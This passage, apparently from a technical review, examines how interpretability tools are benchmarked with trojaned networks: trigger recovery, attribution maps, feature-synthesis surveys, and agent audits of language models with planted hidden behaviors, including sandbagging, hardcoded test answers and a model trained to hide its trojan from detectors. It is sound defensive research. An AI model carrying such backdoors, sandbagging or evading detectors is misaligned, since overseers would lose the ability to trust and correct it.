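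Low recall can result from a weak tool or a flawed benchmark. If the planted trigger is only one of very many strings that work equally well, no method that starts from the target can be expected to single it out. One team proposed two ways to check how tightly an attacker had inserted a trojan. The first is to start a search at the planted trigger and see whether small changes improve on it, which they shouldn't if the insertion is tight. The second is to start from random strings and record how often and how quickly the search finds one that produces the target.

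Training can also reduce unintended triggers. Mazeika and colleagues trained their trojaned image networks to behave normally on incorrect triggers, so that a tool would have one correct trigger to find. They note that without this step, an attack can insert several triggers by accident, so a perfect IoU might not be a reasonable goal.

Whether a tool should get credit for finding an unintended trigger depends on what the test is for. Preventing a model from producing a malicious command requires knowing every string that sets it off, while testing whether a tool gives correct explanations requires knowing whether it found the planted trigger.

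### Identification by people and by agents

Casper and colleagues score feature synthesis tools by whether the images help people identify a trojan's trigger. For each of twelve trojans, survey participants saw synthesized images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The study used ten surveys, one for each of nine tools and one combining the images from all nine. Each survey also included an attention check and went to a separate group of 100 people.

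If a share $p$ of $n$ participants answers correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for 100 people is at most 5 percentage points. The difference between two tools on the same trojan has a standard error of up to 7 points, so a lead of 10 points could easily be luck. Even a tool whose images contain no information would reach 20 correct answers out of 100 about 2 percent of the time. Nine tools and twelve trojans make 108 such results, so two or three that high would appear if every participant guessed.

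Guessing also inflates scores that are above chance. Suppose 40 percent of people choose the right option out of eight, and everyone who doesn't recognize the trigger guesses at random. Then the share who recognize it, $k$, satisfies $k+(1-k)/8=0.40$, which gives 31 percent. Scores also depend on the wrong options. An image of something vaguely metallic with prongs is enough to pick "fork" from a list with no other cutlery, but might not be if the list included a rake.

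Surveys are expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tried an automatic judge, CLIP. This OpenAI model turns images and text into lists of numbers, and gives a picture and its description similar lists. The researchers used it to compare each synthesized image with the eight options, and recorded its confidence in the correct one. People did better and were more consistent, and the researchers still consider human trials the best standard.

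When a language model has a broad hidden behavior, there is no natural list of options to choose from, so an investigator has to come up with the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues use Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, as the investigator. It questions the target model, then submits ten predictions once it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output. Another language model compares these with the planted behavior, and the run succeeds if any of the ten matches. The researchers run the investigator 16 times for each target model with each tool.

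Ten predictions leave a lot of room for luck. If each has an independent chance $q$ of matching, the chance that at least one of $k$ predictions does is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If $q$ were 5 percent, for example, an uninformed investigator making ten predictions would succeed 40 percent of the time. The real rate is hard to know because it depends on how often ordinary guesses such as "flatters the user" happen to be in the benchmark. An investigator that had the list of 14 behaviors could name ten of them and succeed 71 percent of the time without speaking to the target. Errors by the judge also add up over ten predictions. A judge that wrongly accepts 1 percent of incorrect predictions would pass almost 10 percent of runs in which all ten were wrong.

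Sixteen runs on one model give a standard error of up to 12.5 points. The average over all 56 models uses 896 runs, so its standard error would be below 2 points if the runs were independent. But many of the runs share a target model, and the 56 models share 14 behaviors, so the real uncertainty is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that they didn't remove the quirks the original model already had, so an investigator can report a real problem and still fail because nobody planted it.

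### Removing the trojan

Someone who understands how a network produces the target behavior should be able to stop it without damaging anything else. Removal is therefore an indirect test for the question of mechanism, and TrojAI had a score for it called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

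ASR is the attack success rate, and for language models the MMLU exam score replaces accuracy. If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.19 and the exam score from 0.50 to 0.45, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The formula still gives substantial credit to repairs that ruin the model. If a repair leaves the model answering at random, it never shows the target behavior but still gets 0.25 on a four-option exam, so in this example its fidelity would be 0.50. High fidelity is also weak evidence of understanding, since further training might remove a trojan without anyone learning how it worked.

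### Controls

A benchmark needs clean models to catch a tool that calls every model trojaned. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a hidden behavior into all 56 of their target models and told the investigator to identify it, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behavior in a clean model.

A good control for a poisoned network is one that has gone through the same training with harmless data. If the control is an unmodified model, a tool could tell the two apart just by detecting that one was altered. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a trial game with this weakness. A blue team had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. The other three were unmodified public models. In the final game, the benign models had distractor behaviors, which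 make false positives harder to avoid.

Casper and colleagues compare attribution methods with a simple baseline, an edge detector that ignores the network. A pasted clownfish has many edges, so the detector responds strongly to the patch and its output correlates with the trigger mask. An attribution method's score is evidence that the method has extracted something from the network only if it beats this baseline. Random sentences serve as the equivalent baseline for text triggers.

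**An investigator without the tool.** Sheshadri and colleagues' default agent can write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations, like anyone with a chat window. It succeeds in 35.5 percent of runs, so a tool that brings the agent to 36 percent has added next to nothing. Uplift is the difference:

$$\text{uplift}=S_{\text{with tool}}-S_{\text{without tool}}.$$

A hypothetical tool that raises an agent's success rate from 35 to 45 percent has an uplift of 10 percentage points. Subtracting the score without the tool also removes most of the success due to lucky guesses, since the agents with and without the tool each get ten predictions. Casper and colleagues did not need this control because they chose the target labels at random, so the score without a tool is the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

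**Models held back from development.** A developer who tries many versions of a tool on the same models will eventually find one that suits those models by accident. On a test set of six clean and six trojaned models, the best of twenty detectors that guess at random would average a ROC-AUC of about 0.8. TrojAI teams could submit a detector roughly every twelve hours, so they could improve their results on the hidden test set by trial and error. The evaluators kept a separate holdout set to check for this.

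Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their models, covering six behaviors, for designing and tuning tools. Their per-behavior counts still include those models, so part of a tool's reported success may come from models it was tuned on. The eight behaviors not used in development provide the cleanest evidence.

### Scoring the output or the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run the investigator for every change during tuning because that would have taken too long. Instead, a judge decided whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behavior. IoU, recall and ROC-AUC also score the output, whereas the surveys and agent runs score an investigator who must use it to reach a conclusion.

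Tools that score well on their output can still fail to help the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found agents that rarely used a tool, agents that followed its false leads, and agents that saw the right evidence but didn't know how to interpret it. For example, one target model hardcodes answers to impossible programming tasks. A sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. But the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoded answers.

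A judge who already knows the planted behavior only has to recognize that the hint fits, while an investigator has to think of the behavior among all the things that might be wrong with a model. Output scores are therefore likely to overstate how useful a tool is. But they measure the tool more directly, because an investigator's score also depends on the investigator's skill, its token budget, and how the tool presents its results. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, so a tool that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no uplift could still help a stronger model. An experimenter with both scores can tell whether a failed audit calls for a better investigator or a better tool.

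## Testing attribution methods on inputs that contain the trigger

The simplest way to test an attribution method with a trojan is to give it a triggered input, such as the harvester with a yellow square, and check whether its map highlights the trigger. This test is easy because the experimenter already has an input that sets off the trojan, and finding one is the hardest part of an investigation. A method that fails here is unlikely to help someone who has no such input.

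### How the methods compute their maps

A network's score for a label depends smoothly on the pixel values, so a computer can work out how fast the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The plain gradient method uses this rate of change as the pixel's importance. For class $c$ and pixel $i$ of image $x$,

$$M_i=\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and one backward pass through the network gives the value for every pixel. The weakness is that a gradient only measures the effect of small changes. Once a network is certain that it sees the trigger, a slight change to one trigger pixel may hardly affect the score, even though removing the whole square would change the label.

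Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a reference image $x'$, often a black one, and adding up the gradients as the reference gradually turns into the real image:

$$M_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If the reference is black, the factor $x_i-x'_i$ gives every black pixel a score of zero, so a black trigger would not show up on the map however much the network relied on it.

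Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. In a ResNet-50, this layer outputs 7 by 7 grids of activations for a 224 by 224 image. Grad-CAM combines them into one 7 by 7 map and enlarges it to the size of the image. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can't trace the outline of a small trigger. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the map by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network.

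Perturbation-based methods change the input and observe the output. Occlusion slides a patch over the image, feature ablation removes the cells of a fixed grid one at a time, and LIME covers many random combinations of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which regions are visible. These methods can miss a trigger that is large compared with the pieces they remove. If the network still recognizes a 60-pixel square when any one part of it is covered, no single part appears to matter. These methods are also slow because they run the network on many altered copies of the image. Lin and colleagues report that feature ablation took more than 75 seconds to produce one map on VGG-16, an older image classifier.

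### Highlighting a patch

Lin and colleagues trojaned 36 networks, twelve each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of the networks had one trigger, a gray square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. Each of the others had eight triggers that differed in texture, color or shape, each with its own target label. The researchers added triggers to 100 validation images and ran seven attribution methods on the images that the network then misclassified.

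To turn a map into a region, they ran an edge-finding algorithm on it and drew the smallest rectangle around all the edges. They scored the rectangle by IoU, recovering rate, and recovering difference, which is the share of pixels that still differ from the original photograph after the repair. The table averages the IoU and the recovering rate over all 36 networks.

| Method | Uses | Mean IoU | Mean recovering rate |
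|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Gradients | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Feature ablation | Perturbation | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| LIME | Perturbation | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that six of the seven methods fail to highlight the whole trigger and that only LIME can uncover all of it. The recovering rate supports this, but LIME has the second-lowest IoU, probably because it often highlights much more than the trigger. On networks whose triggers differed in shape, its IoU was only 0.13 to 0.18. If the rectangle drawn around LIME's highlights contained the whole trigger in those cases, it was roughly six to eight times as large as the trigger. Using a rectangle may also lower the IoU, since one stray highlight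 far from the trigger can stretch it across the image.

Larger triggers were often harder to remove. On VGG-16, all seven methods had a higher recovering rate for a 20-pixel square in the corner than for a 60-pixel square there. The best rate for the larger square was 0.64. Position also mattered for methods that divide the image into fixed steps or cells. Occlusion's IoU for the 60-pixel square fell from 0.54 in the corner to 0.10 at random positions.

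Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods from Captum, a library of attribution tools, on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans. For each method, they averaged the correlation between the attribution map and the patch's footprint over 100 triggered images, then compared the average with that of the edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. The plain gradient method, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling did modestly better on average. Their list of better methods omits integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They warn that occlusion has weaknesses with very small features, very large features and sets of features.

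Some of the poor results may come from the scoring method. A map correlates positively with a mask of ones and zeros only if its average value is higher inside the patch than outside. Many gradient-based maps contain both positive and negative values, which can cancel out over the patch. A map could therefore have a correlation near zero even if its values were far larger in magnitude over the clownfish than elsewhere and a person would see the clownfish at once.

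Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found that their three gradient-based methods did consistently better when they used absolute values. Grad-CAM and its relatives did better when they explained the network's class probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better when they explained the logits, the raw class scores used to compute those probabilities.

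### The BackX benchmark

Yang and colleagues call their benchmark BackX, and begin with four criteria for a faithful one:

- The benchmark must not change the network that the methods are explaining, which rules out retraining it.
- The inputs must stay close to those the network was trained on. Replacing pixels with zeros or noise breaks this rule.
- There must be a correct answer to check the map against.
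- The score must respond when the map changes.

They object that Lin and colleagues' benchmark doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change of label, and that comparing regions is too coarse a measure. They score BackX highest on the criteria, with 3.5 points out of 4, but they aren't neutral judges of their own benchmark.

BackX uses two kinds of trigger, a watermark blended into part of the photograph and an invisible pattern computed separately for each image. The main networks were trained on data with 10 percent of examples poisoned, about 300 times the rate Casper and colleagues used for each patch trojan. The watermark trojans worked on nearly 100 percent of images.

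For each triggered image $\tilde x$, the researchers take the pixels that a method ranks highest, replace them with the pixels of the clean original $x$, and run the network on the repaired image $\hat x$. They then measure how often the target label survives, and how many of the trigger's pixels the method found. They also measure how far the repair moves the logits of the target label $t$ and the true label $y$ back to normal:

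$$D_t=\frac{f_t(\hat x)-f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde x)-f_t(x)},\qquad D_y=\frac{f_y(\hat x)-f_y(\tilde x)}{f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde x)}.$$

A perfect repair gives $D_t=0$ and $D_y=1$. If the target's logit is 12 with the trigger and 2 without it, and the repair lowers it to 4, then $D_t$ is 0.2. The researchers use both numbers because a method could find pixels whose repair lowers the target's logit without restoring the true label's. All nine methods they tested were better at lowering the target's logit than at restoring the true label's.

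Gradient-based and integration-based methods generally did better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which enlarge a coarse map. Gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Integration-based methods did best on German traffic signs and were more stable across datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image, was among the best at locating the trigger. More visible watermarks were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network learns an obvious trigger by adjusting its weights only slightly, so the trigger need not attract more of its attention.

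The ranking is hard to compare with the earlier ones because BackX leaves out all perturbation-based methods, including occlusion and LIME, on the grounds that they are unreliable and computationally demanding. Occlusion was the best method in Casper and colleagues' test, and LIME had the highest recovering rate in Lin and colleagues'. However, Guided Grad-CAM clearly beat plain Grad-CAM in both BackX and Lin and colleagues' experiments.

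### When the network needs only part of the trigger

These scores treat the whole trigger as the correct answer, but a network trained on a clownfish patch may have learned to respond only to the stripes. A map that highlights just the stripes would then be more accurate than the answer key. If the stripes filled half of a 64 by 64 patch, that map would have an IoU of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.69 with the patch's footprint. By that standard, the IoU values of 0.4 to 0.5 in Lin and colleagues' results look more reasonable.

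One of their examples supports the objection. On an AlexNet with a small trigger, the plain gradient method found the trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels left after the repair were still enough to produce the target label.

The best reply is to replace the highlighted pixels and check whether the trojan still works. If the network relied only on those pixels, replacing them should stop the trojan, whatever the size of the footprint. On VGG-16 networks with large triggers, the plain gradient method highlighted only the area around the trigger's edges, and the network could still assign the target label to the repaired image using pixels that the map had left out. The recovering rates in the table, all below 0.9, suggest that this happened often.

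This reply is incomplete, because any of several fragments of the trigger might activate the trojan. A map could highlight one sufficient fragment and still fail the repair test, since another fragment keeps the trojan working. To check, an experimenter could paste only the highlighted pixels into a clean photograph. If the target label appears, those pixels are sufficient, and the repair test then shows whether anything else is too.

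Yang and colleagues blend their watermark into many different photographs and argue that a trigger with nearly 100 percent success must cause the change in prediction. This shows that the trigger as a whole causes the target label, but not that every pixel contributes. The objection therefore still applies to their count of the trigger pixels a method finds, but less to their scores based on repaired images.

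The objection is strongest against Casper and colleagues' comparison with an edge detector. An edge detector outlines the whole clownfish, so it would score higher than a map that correctly highlights only the stripes. However, occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on the same footprints, so a method that uses the network can do better than this baseline. The objection also doesn't apply to a map that highlights the hay around a harvester and none of the trigger.

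### Faults that the user doesn't suspect

In practice, people usually have ordinary inputs and no idea what might be wrong. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested both situations on 24 abnormal ResNet-50 networks, six of them trojaned, and used twelve normal networks that differed only in their random starting point as a reference. For each image, they divided the average distance between the abnormal network's map $z$ and the normal networks' maps $z_1,\dots,z_n$ by the average distance among the normal maps:

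$$A=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(z_i,z_j)}.$$

A value well above 1 means the map is unusual. In a mix of 40 triggered and 40 ordinary images, this score separated the two groups with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.94 for all four attribution methods and all six trojans.

The results were much worse on 50 randomly chosen ordinary images, where a method flagged a network if its average score exceeded that of every normal network. Guided backpropagation flagged four of the six trojaned networks, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM three each, and integrated gradients one. A normal network would have the highest average about once in 13 tries, so one out of six is close to chance. No attribution method flagged any of the three networks trained without one of the categories.

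Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy. Real networks differ in much more than their random starting points, and half of the trojans came from poisoning 30 to 50 percent of the training data. Their test for separating triggered images is also looser than Lin and colleagues' standard, because a map only has to look unusual, not highlight the trigger.

A map can also highlight a trigger that the network ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital's text tag on an X-ray, and compared them with normal networks. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it produced the associated label more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time. They then gave both networks images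 with the cue and measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the cue. On their similarity scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for a tag on photographs of dogs:

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
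| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag almost equally well in both networks. For the plain gradient method, the network that ignores the tag even scores higher. The gap is wider on hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scores 0.67 on the network that relies on the tag and 0.46 on the one that doesn't. The patch benchmarks evaluate maps from trojaned networks, so a method may get credit for highlighting a clownfish just because the clownfish stands out. An edge detector guards against this indirectly, but running the method on a clean network with the same triggered images would be a more direct check.

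Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge from explanations whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the defective classifier a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw results from TCAV. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept the user chooses, so the user must already suspect the right concept.

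*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a score that is comparable across types of explanation and argues that some types may detect unknown cues.

### Language models and training data

For a language model, an attribution method assigns importance to words or pieces of words. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how much the trigger words contribute to the prediction through attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words. It compares trojaned models with clean ones given the same kind of text, a control that the patch benchmarks lack. In the heads that shift their attention to the trigger, the contribution was larger in the trojaned models.

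Finding the trigger this way works best when the trigger is a word. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that integrated gradients concentrated on a trigger word, but had no single word to highlight when the trigger was a property of the whole text. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) avoids this problem by using attribution only to detect whether an input is triggered, not to locate the trigger. It achieved near-perfect ROC-AUC on a simple trigger, on a trigger that required the model to infer a user's job from a biography, and on a model trained to hide its trojan from detectors that read its activations. On the simple trigger, competing methods also did well once the model had learned the trojan thoroughly.

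Attribution can also rank a model's internal features instead of its input words. *LLM Forensics* (2026) ranks features by activation times gradient in models with a trojan that makes them answer in French. In late layers, a feature can rank high because it helps produce the French words, even if changing it doesn't control the trojan. Three features in layer 31 of one model were among the top 20 on 92, 92 and 68 percent of prompts, and the paper uses them to argue that attribution results need to be tested separately by intervention.

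Some attribution methods look for the training examples responsible for an output. Data poisoning is a good test of these methods because whoever plants the trojan knows which examples carry it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) poisoned 1 percent of CIFAR-10 with small black-and-white grids, and its best method retrieved the responsible examples almost perfectly. *Daunce* (2025) tested attribution on fine-tuned commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, without access to their internals. For queries that set off the trojan, the examples it ranked highest consistently included poisoned ones, though the paper shows only a random selection of queries and does not report a score.

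*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) used a harder trojan, which works only when the trigger appears in a certain kind of prompt. The attack success rate was 80.9 percent, and the model behaved normally on about 94 percent of the controls, which included other kinds of prompts containing the trigger. The researchers ranked the training examples with TracIn, which compares the gradients of training examples with those of the output being explained. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every poisoned example ranks above every clean one.

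As in BackX, the result depended heavily on which output the method explained. TracIn scored 0.872 when it explained the logit of the answer and 0.481 when it explained the loss on the response, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. Another method, which looks for training examples that the model represents similarly, picked more harmless examples containing the trigger than random selection would. To test the best ranking, the researchers removed its top 10 percent of examples from the training data. The attack success rate fell to about 5 percent, with little change in accuracy on clean prompts.

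## Testing tools that synthesize the trigger for image classifiers

Feature synthesis tools need only the network and a label, while attribution methods need an input that contains the trigger. For example, given the label "cicada", a feature synthesis tool has to produce images that let a person tell that forks set off the trojan. Casper and colleagues tested nine of these tools on the twelve trojans in their ResNet-50, and a 2024 competition added four more methods.

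### How the search works

Unlike training, feature synthesis keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. The computer typically starts from random pixels and calculates the same gradients as the plain gradient method. It uses them to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the "cicada" score, rather than displaying them as a map, and repeats this many times.

A fork can appear anywhere in any photograph, so several tools look for a small patch that works across many photographs at once. They minimize

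$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,\tau}\big[-\ln P(c\mid x,\,p,\,\ell,\,\tau)\big]+\lambda R(p).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the network gives the target label $c$ when the patch $p$, after a random distortion $\tau$, sits at a random position $\ell$ in a random photograph $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $x$, $\tau$ and $\ell$. $R$ is a penalty on unreadable patches, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. One common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. It is zero for a patch of a single color and large for speckle.

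Without such constraints, the search tends to produce noise, because a classifier gives high scores to many patterns that mean nothing to people. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) reports that searching pixel by pixel often produces adversarial noise instead of the true trigger, and that this leads to false alarms on clean models.

However, the constraints come from the tool's designer, not the network. A tool that can draw only objects will draw an object even if the trigger is a texture. The organizers' post *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes this as a choice between weak and strong priors, which are a tool's built-in preferences for some images over others. It predicts that tools with strong priors will do well on this benchmark because people can recognize all the triggers. A good score here is therefore weak evidence that a tool would find a trigger people can't recognize.

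### The nine tools

TABOR has the weakest prior. It optimizes a pattern together with a mask that sets where the pattern covers the photograph, and it penalizes large masks. In the original tests, it recovered triggers a few pixels in size but was less successful with larger ones. Casper and colleagues reproduced the results on small triggers, then tuned the settings for their own trojans and let the mask cover the whole image for the style trojans.

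Feature visualization creates an image that strongly activates one neuron. Casper and colleagues visualized the output neuron for the target label and, separately, ten neurons in the layer before it. To choose the ten, they ran validation images through the network, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and took the neurons that raised the target label's score the most on average.

They also tried two ways of representing the image. The Fourier version builds it from waves and adjusts the strength of each wave. The other uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position and tends to draw smooth shapes. This gives four variants of feature visualization.

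Adversarial patches come from research on attacking classifiers, and use the formula above with total variation as the penalty. Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) use the same formula, but the search adjusts the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, rather than adjusting pixels directly. The patch therefore tends to have the shapes and textures of real objects.

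RFLA did best of the seven existing tools, so Casper and colleagues developed two variants of it. RFLA-Gen fine-tunes the whole generator, which can then produce any number of different patches. SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) uses synthesized patches only as a guide to real pictures:

1. It synthesizes ten RFLA patches for the target label.
2. It runs these and about 265,000 natural pictures through the network, and records the activations in the layer before the output.
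3. It keeps the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of any synthesized patch. It skips pictures for which the target label is among the network's top ten guesses, since they may simply show the target.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 validation images and keeps the ten pictures that raise the network's confidence in the target the most.

The comparison in step 3 gives more weight to synthesized patches that fooled the network more often, and less weight to activations that vary more across the patches relative to their mean. Activation $j$ gets the weight $w_j=\max(0,\,1-\sigma_j/\mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and standard deviation over the ten patches. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the weight is 0.75.

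SNAFUE can only return pictures from its collection, so Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection of natural pictures to test whether SNAFUE would find them. SNAFUE returned the trigger among its final ten pictures for only two of the four trojans. One possible cause is the filter in step 3. A trojaned network that sees the clownfish picture on its own may well answer "albatross", and the filter would then discard the trigger as a picture of the target.

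### What people recognized

Casper and colleagues gave every tool the target label. For the class-universal trojans, the tools that insert a feature into photographs also used photographs from the right category, such as wallets. Someone looking for an unknown fault would have neither piece of information, so they would have to run the tool on all 1,000 labels and decide which results looked suspicious.

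Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers showed people the ten that scored best on the tool's objective. The ten surveys had 1,000 participants in total. Participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, which were pictures for the patch and style trojans and words for the natural feature trojans. The researchers chose wrong options with colors or meanings similar to the trigger's, and excluded people who failed the attention check.

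The table shows the average percentage of people who chose correctly. Guessing would give 12.5 percent.

| Tool | Patch trojans | Style trojans | Natural feature trojans | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier visualization, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier visualization, output neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN visualization, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
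| CPPN visualization, output neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People found the right answer 47 percent of the time with RFLA, the best single tool, and 49 percent of the time when they saw the images from all nine tools. The difference was not statistically significant.

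Casper and colleagues conclude that investigators should use several tools together instead of looking for one best method, since tools succeed and fail on different trojans in ways that are hard to predict. For example, 98 percent of people identified the fork from RFLA's images, but only 1 percent did from those of its close relative, RFLA-Gen. For the strawberry, 69 percent succeeded with RFLA-Gen and 10 percent with RFLA. A different set of twelve trojans could easily reverse the ranking of the best four tools.

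But showing people everything at once was a poor way to combine the tools. On all twelve trojans, the combined group did worse than the group with the best single tool for that trojan. Using the best tool for each trojan would have given a score of 72 percent, although that figure is slightly inflated because it takes the highest of nine noisy results each time. People probably had trouble telling the useful images from the misleading ones.

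An investigator with access to the network can test guesses, which the survey participants couldn't do. If the images suggest either a fork or a rake, the investigator can collect photographs of both and see which ones the network labels "cicada". The survey therefore understates how useful a tool is to an investigator, who can test the remaining candidates once the tool has narrowed the trigger down to a few.

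Some low scores show that a tool misled people. None of the 100 participants who saw the CPPN output-neuron images for elephant skin chose the right answer. Random guessing would produce this result in about two of every million surveys.

High scores can also mislead. TABOR's images scored 47 percent on the strawberry trojan and 45 percent on the jellybeans trojan. Casper and colleagues say that its images looked essentially like random noise, and suspect that for some style trojans the noise resembled the right option more than the others. A score of 45 percent on one trojan is therefore poor evidence that a tool found the trigger, even though guessing is very unlikely to produce it, while scores near 100 percent are much more convincing.

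In the CPPN version, visualizing the output neuron worked better than visualizing inner neurons, scoring 37 percent against 24. Both Fourier versions scored at chance, so their results don't show which neurons are better to visualize. Casper and colleagues think that a network usually recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that visualizing several inner neurons produces distracting images. Their selection method may also have contributed. Few of the validation images used to choose the neurons would have contained the trigger, so a neuron that matters for recognizing ordinary cicadas could have been chosen over one that responds to forks. The software also produced gray squares in place of some inner-neuron images.

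Casper and colleagues argue that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution methods. The tests of the two kinds of tool use different scores, so we can't tell how large the difference is. But the attribution methods had images containing the trigger, while RFLA helped nearly all participants identify the fork trigger without any such images.

### Style trojans

The style trojans were the hardest to find, even though they had far higher attack success rates than the natural feature trojans. The three best tools averaged 71 to 80 percent on the natural feature trojans and 10 to 13 percent on the style trojans. A trojan's attack success rate is evidently a poor guide to how easily these tools reveal it.

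The natural feature trojans have the advantage that their triggers are common objects, which a generator trained on photographs draws best. The network also learned these triggers from many different forks and sandwiches, so an image of almost any fork might be enough. A style has no outline to draw, and participants had to match it to a picture of a texture.

The small size of some tools' outputs can explain only part of the difficulty of revealing style trojans. RFLA, SNAFUE and adversarial patches produce a small patch, while a style changes the whole photograph. But feature visualization fills the whole image, as TABOR did on these trojans, and neither reliably revealed the styles.

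After the competition, the organizers suggested two other explanations. Current techniques may be unable to show a style clearly, or these styles may be too hard for survey participants to recognize in any form. Showing participants photographs that have the elephant-skin style would show which is right. If most people then picked the right option, the problem would be the tools; otherwise, the style questions would be a bad test of any tool.

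### CLIP as a judge

Casper and colleagues also gave CLIP, their automatic judge, the survey questions. Its average confidence in the correct option was between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the tool, compared with 0.125 for random guessing. People's averages ranged from 12 to 47 percent.

On the fork trojan, CLIP's confidence in "fork" was at most 0.05 for every tool, including the one whose images 98 percent of people recognized. A benchmark scored by CLIP would therefore have missed one of the clearest successes in the study. CLIP did much better on the sandwich trojan, where its confidence reached 0.95 for one tool.

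The comparison puts CLIP at a slight disadvantage. People saw all ten images together and could look for common features, while CLIP rated each image separately. The researchers averaged CLIP's confidence across the images, except for the inner-neuron tools, where they used only the image on which CLIP was most confident. CLIP was also trained on ordinary pictures and captions, whereas most synthesized images look like neither photographs nor drawings.

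### The SaTML 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had from September 2023 to March 2024 to beat the 49 percent record for a prize of $4,000. They submitted ten images or captions for each of the twelve trojans, and the organizers surveyed 100 people per entry. In a second challenge, entrants could use any method to name the triggers of the four secret natural feature trojans, with one guess each.

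*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the four featured methods, which are listed here in the order of their survey results.

**RFLA-Gen2** came from a team at the South Korean university UNIST. Like RFLA-Gen, it fine-tunes BigGAN to generate patches that make the network predict the target label, and it penalizes patches that resemble the target. Unlike RFLA-Gen, it also compares the trojaned network's mistakes with those of a clean network. A network that has learned to classify spoons as lawn mowers may also start to misclassify similar-looking categories the same way. A generated patch that looks like one of these newly misclassified categories is more likely to show the trigger.

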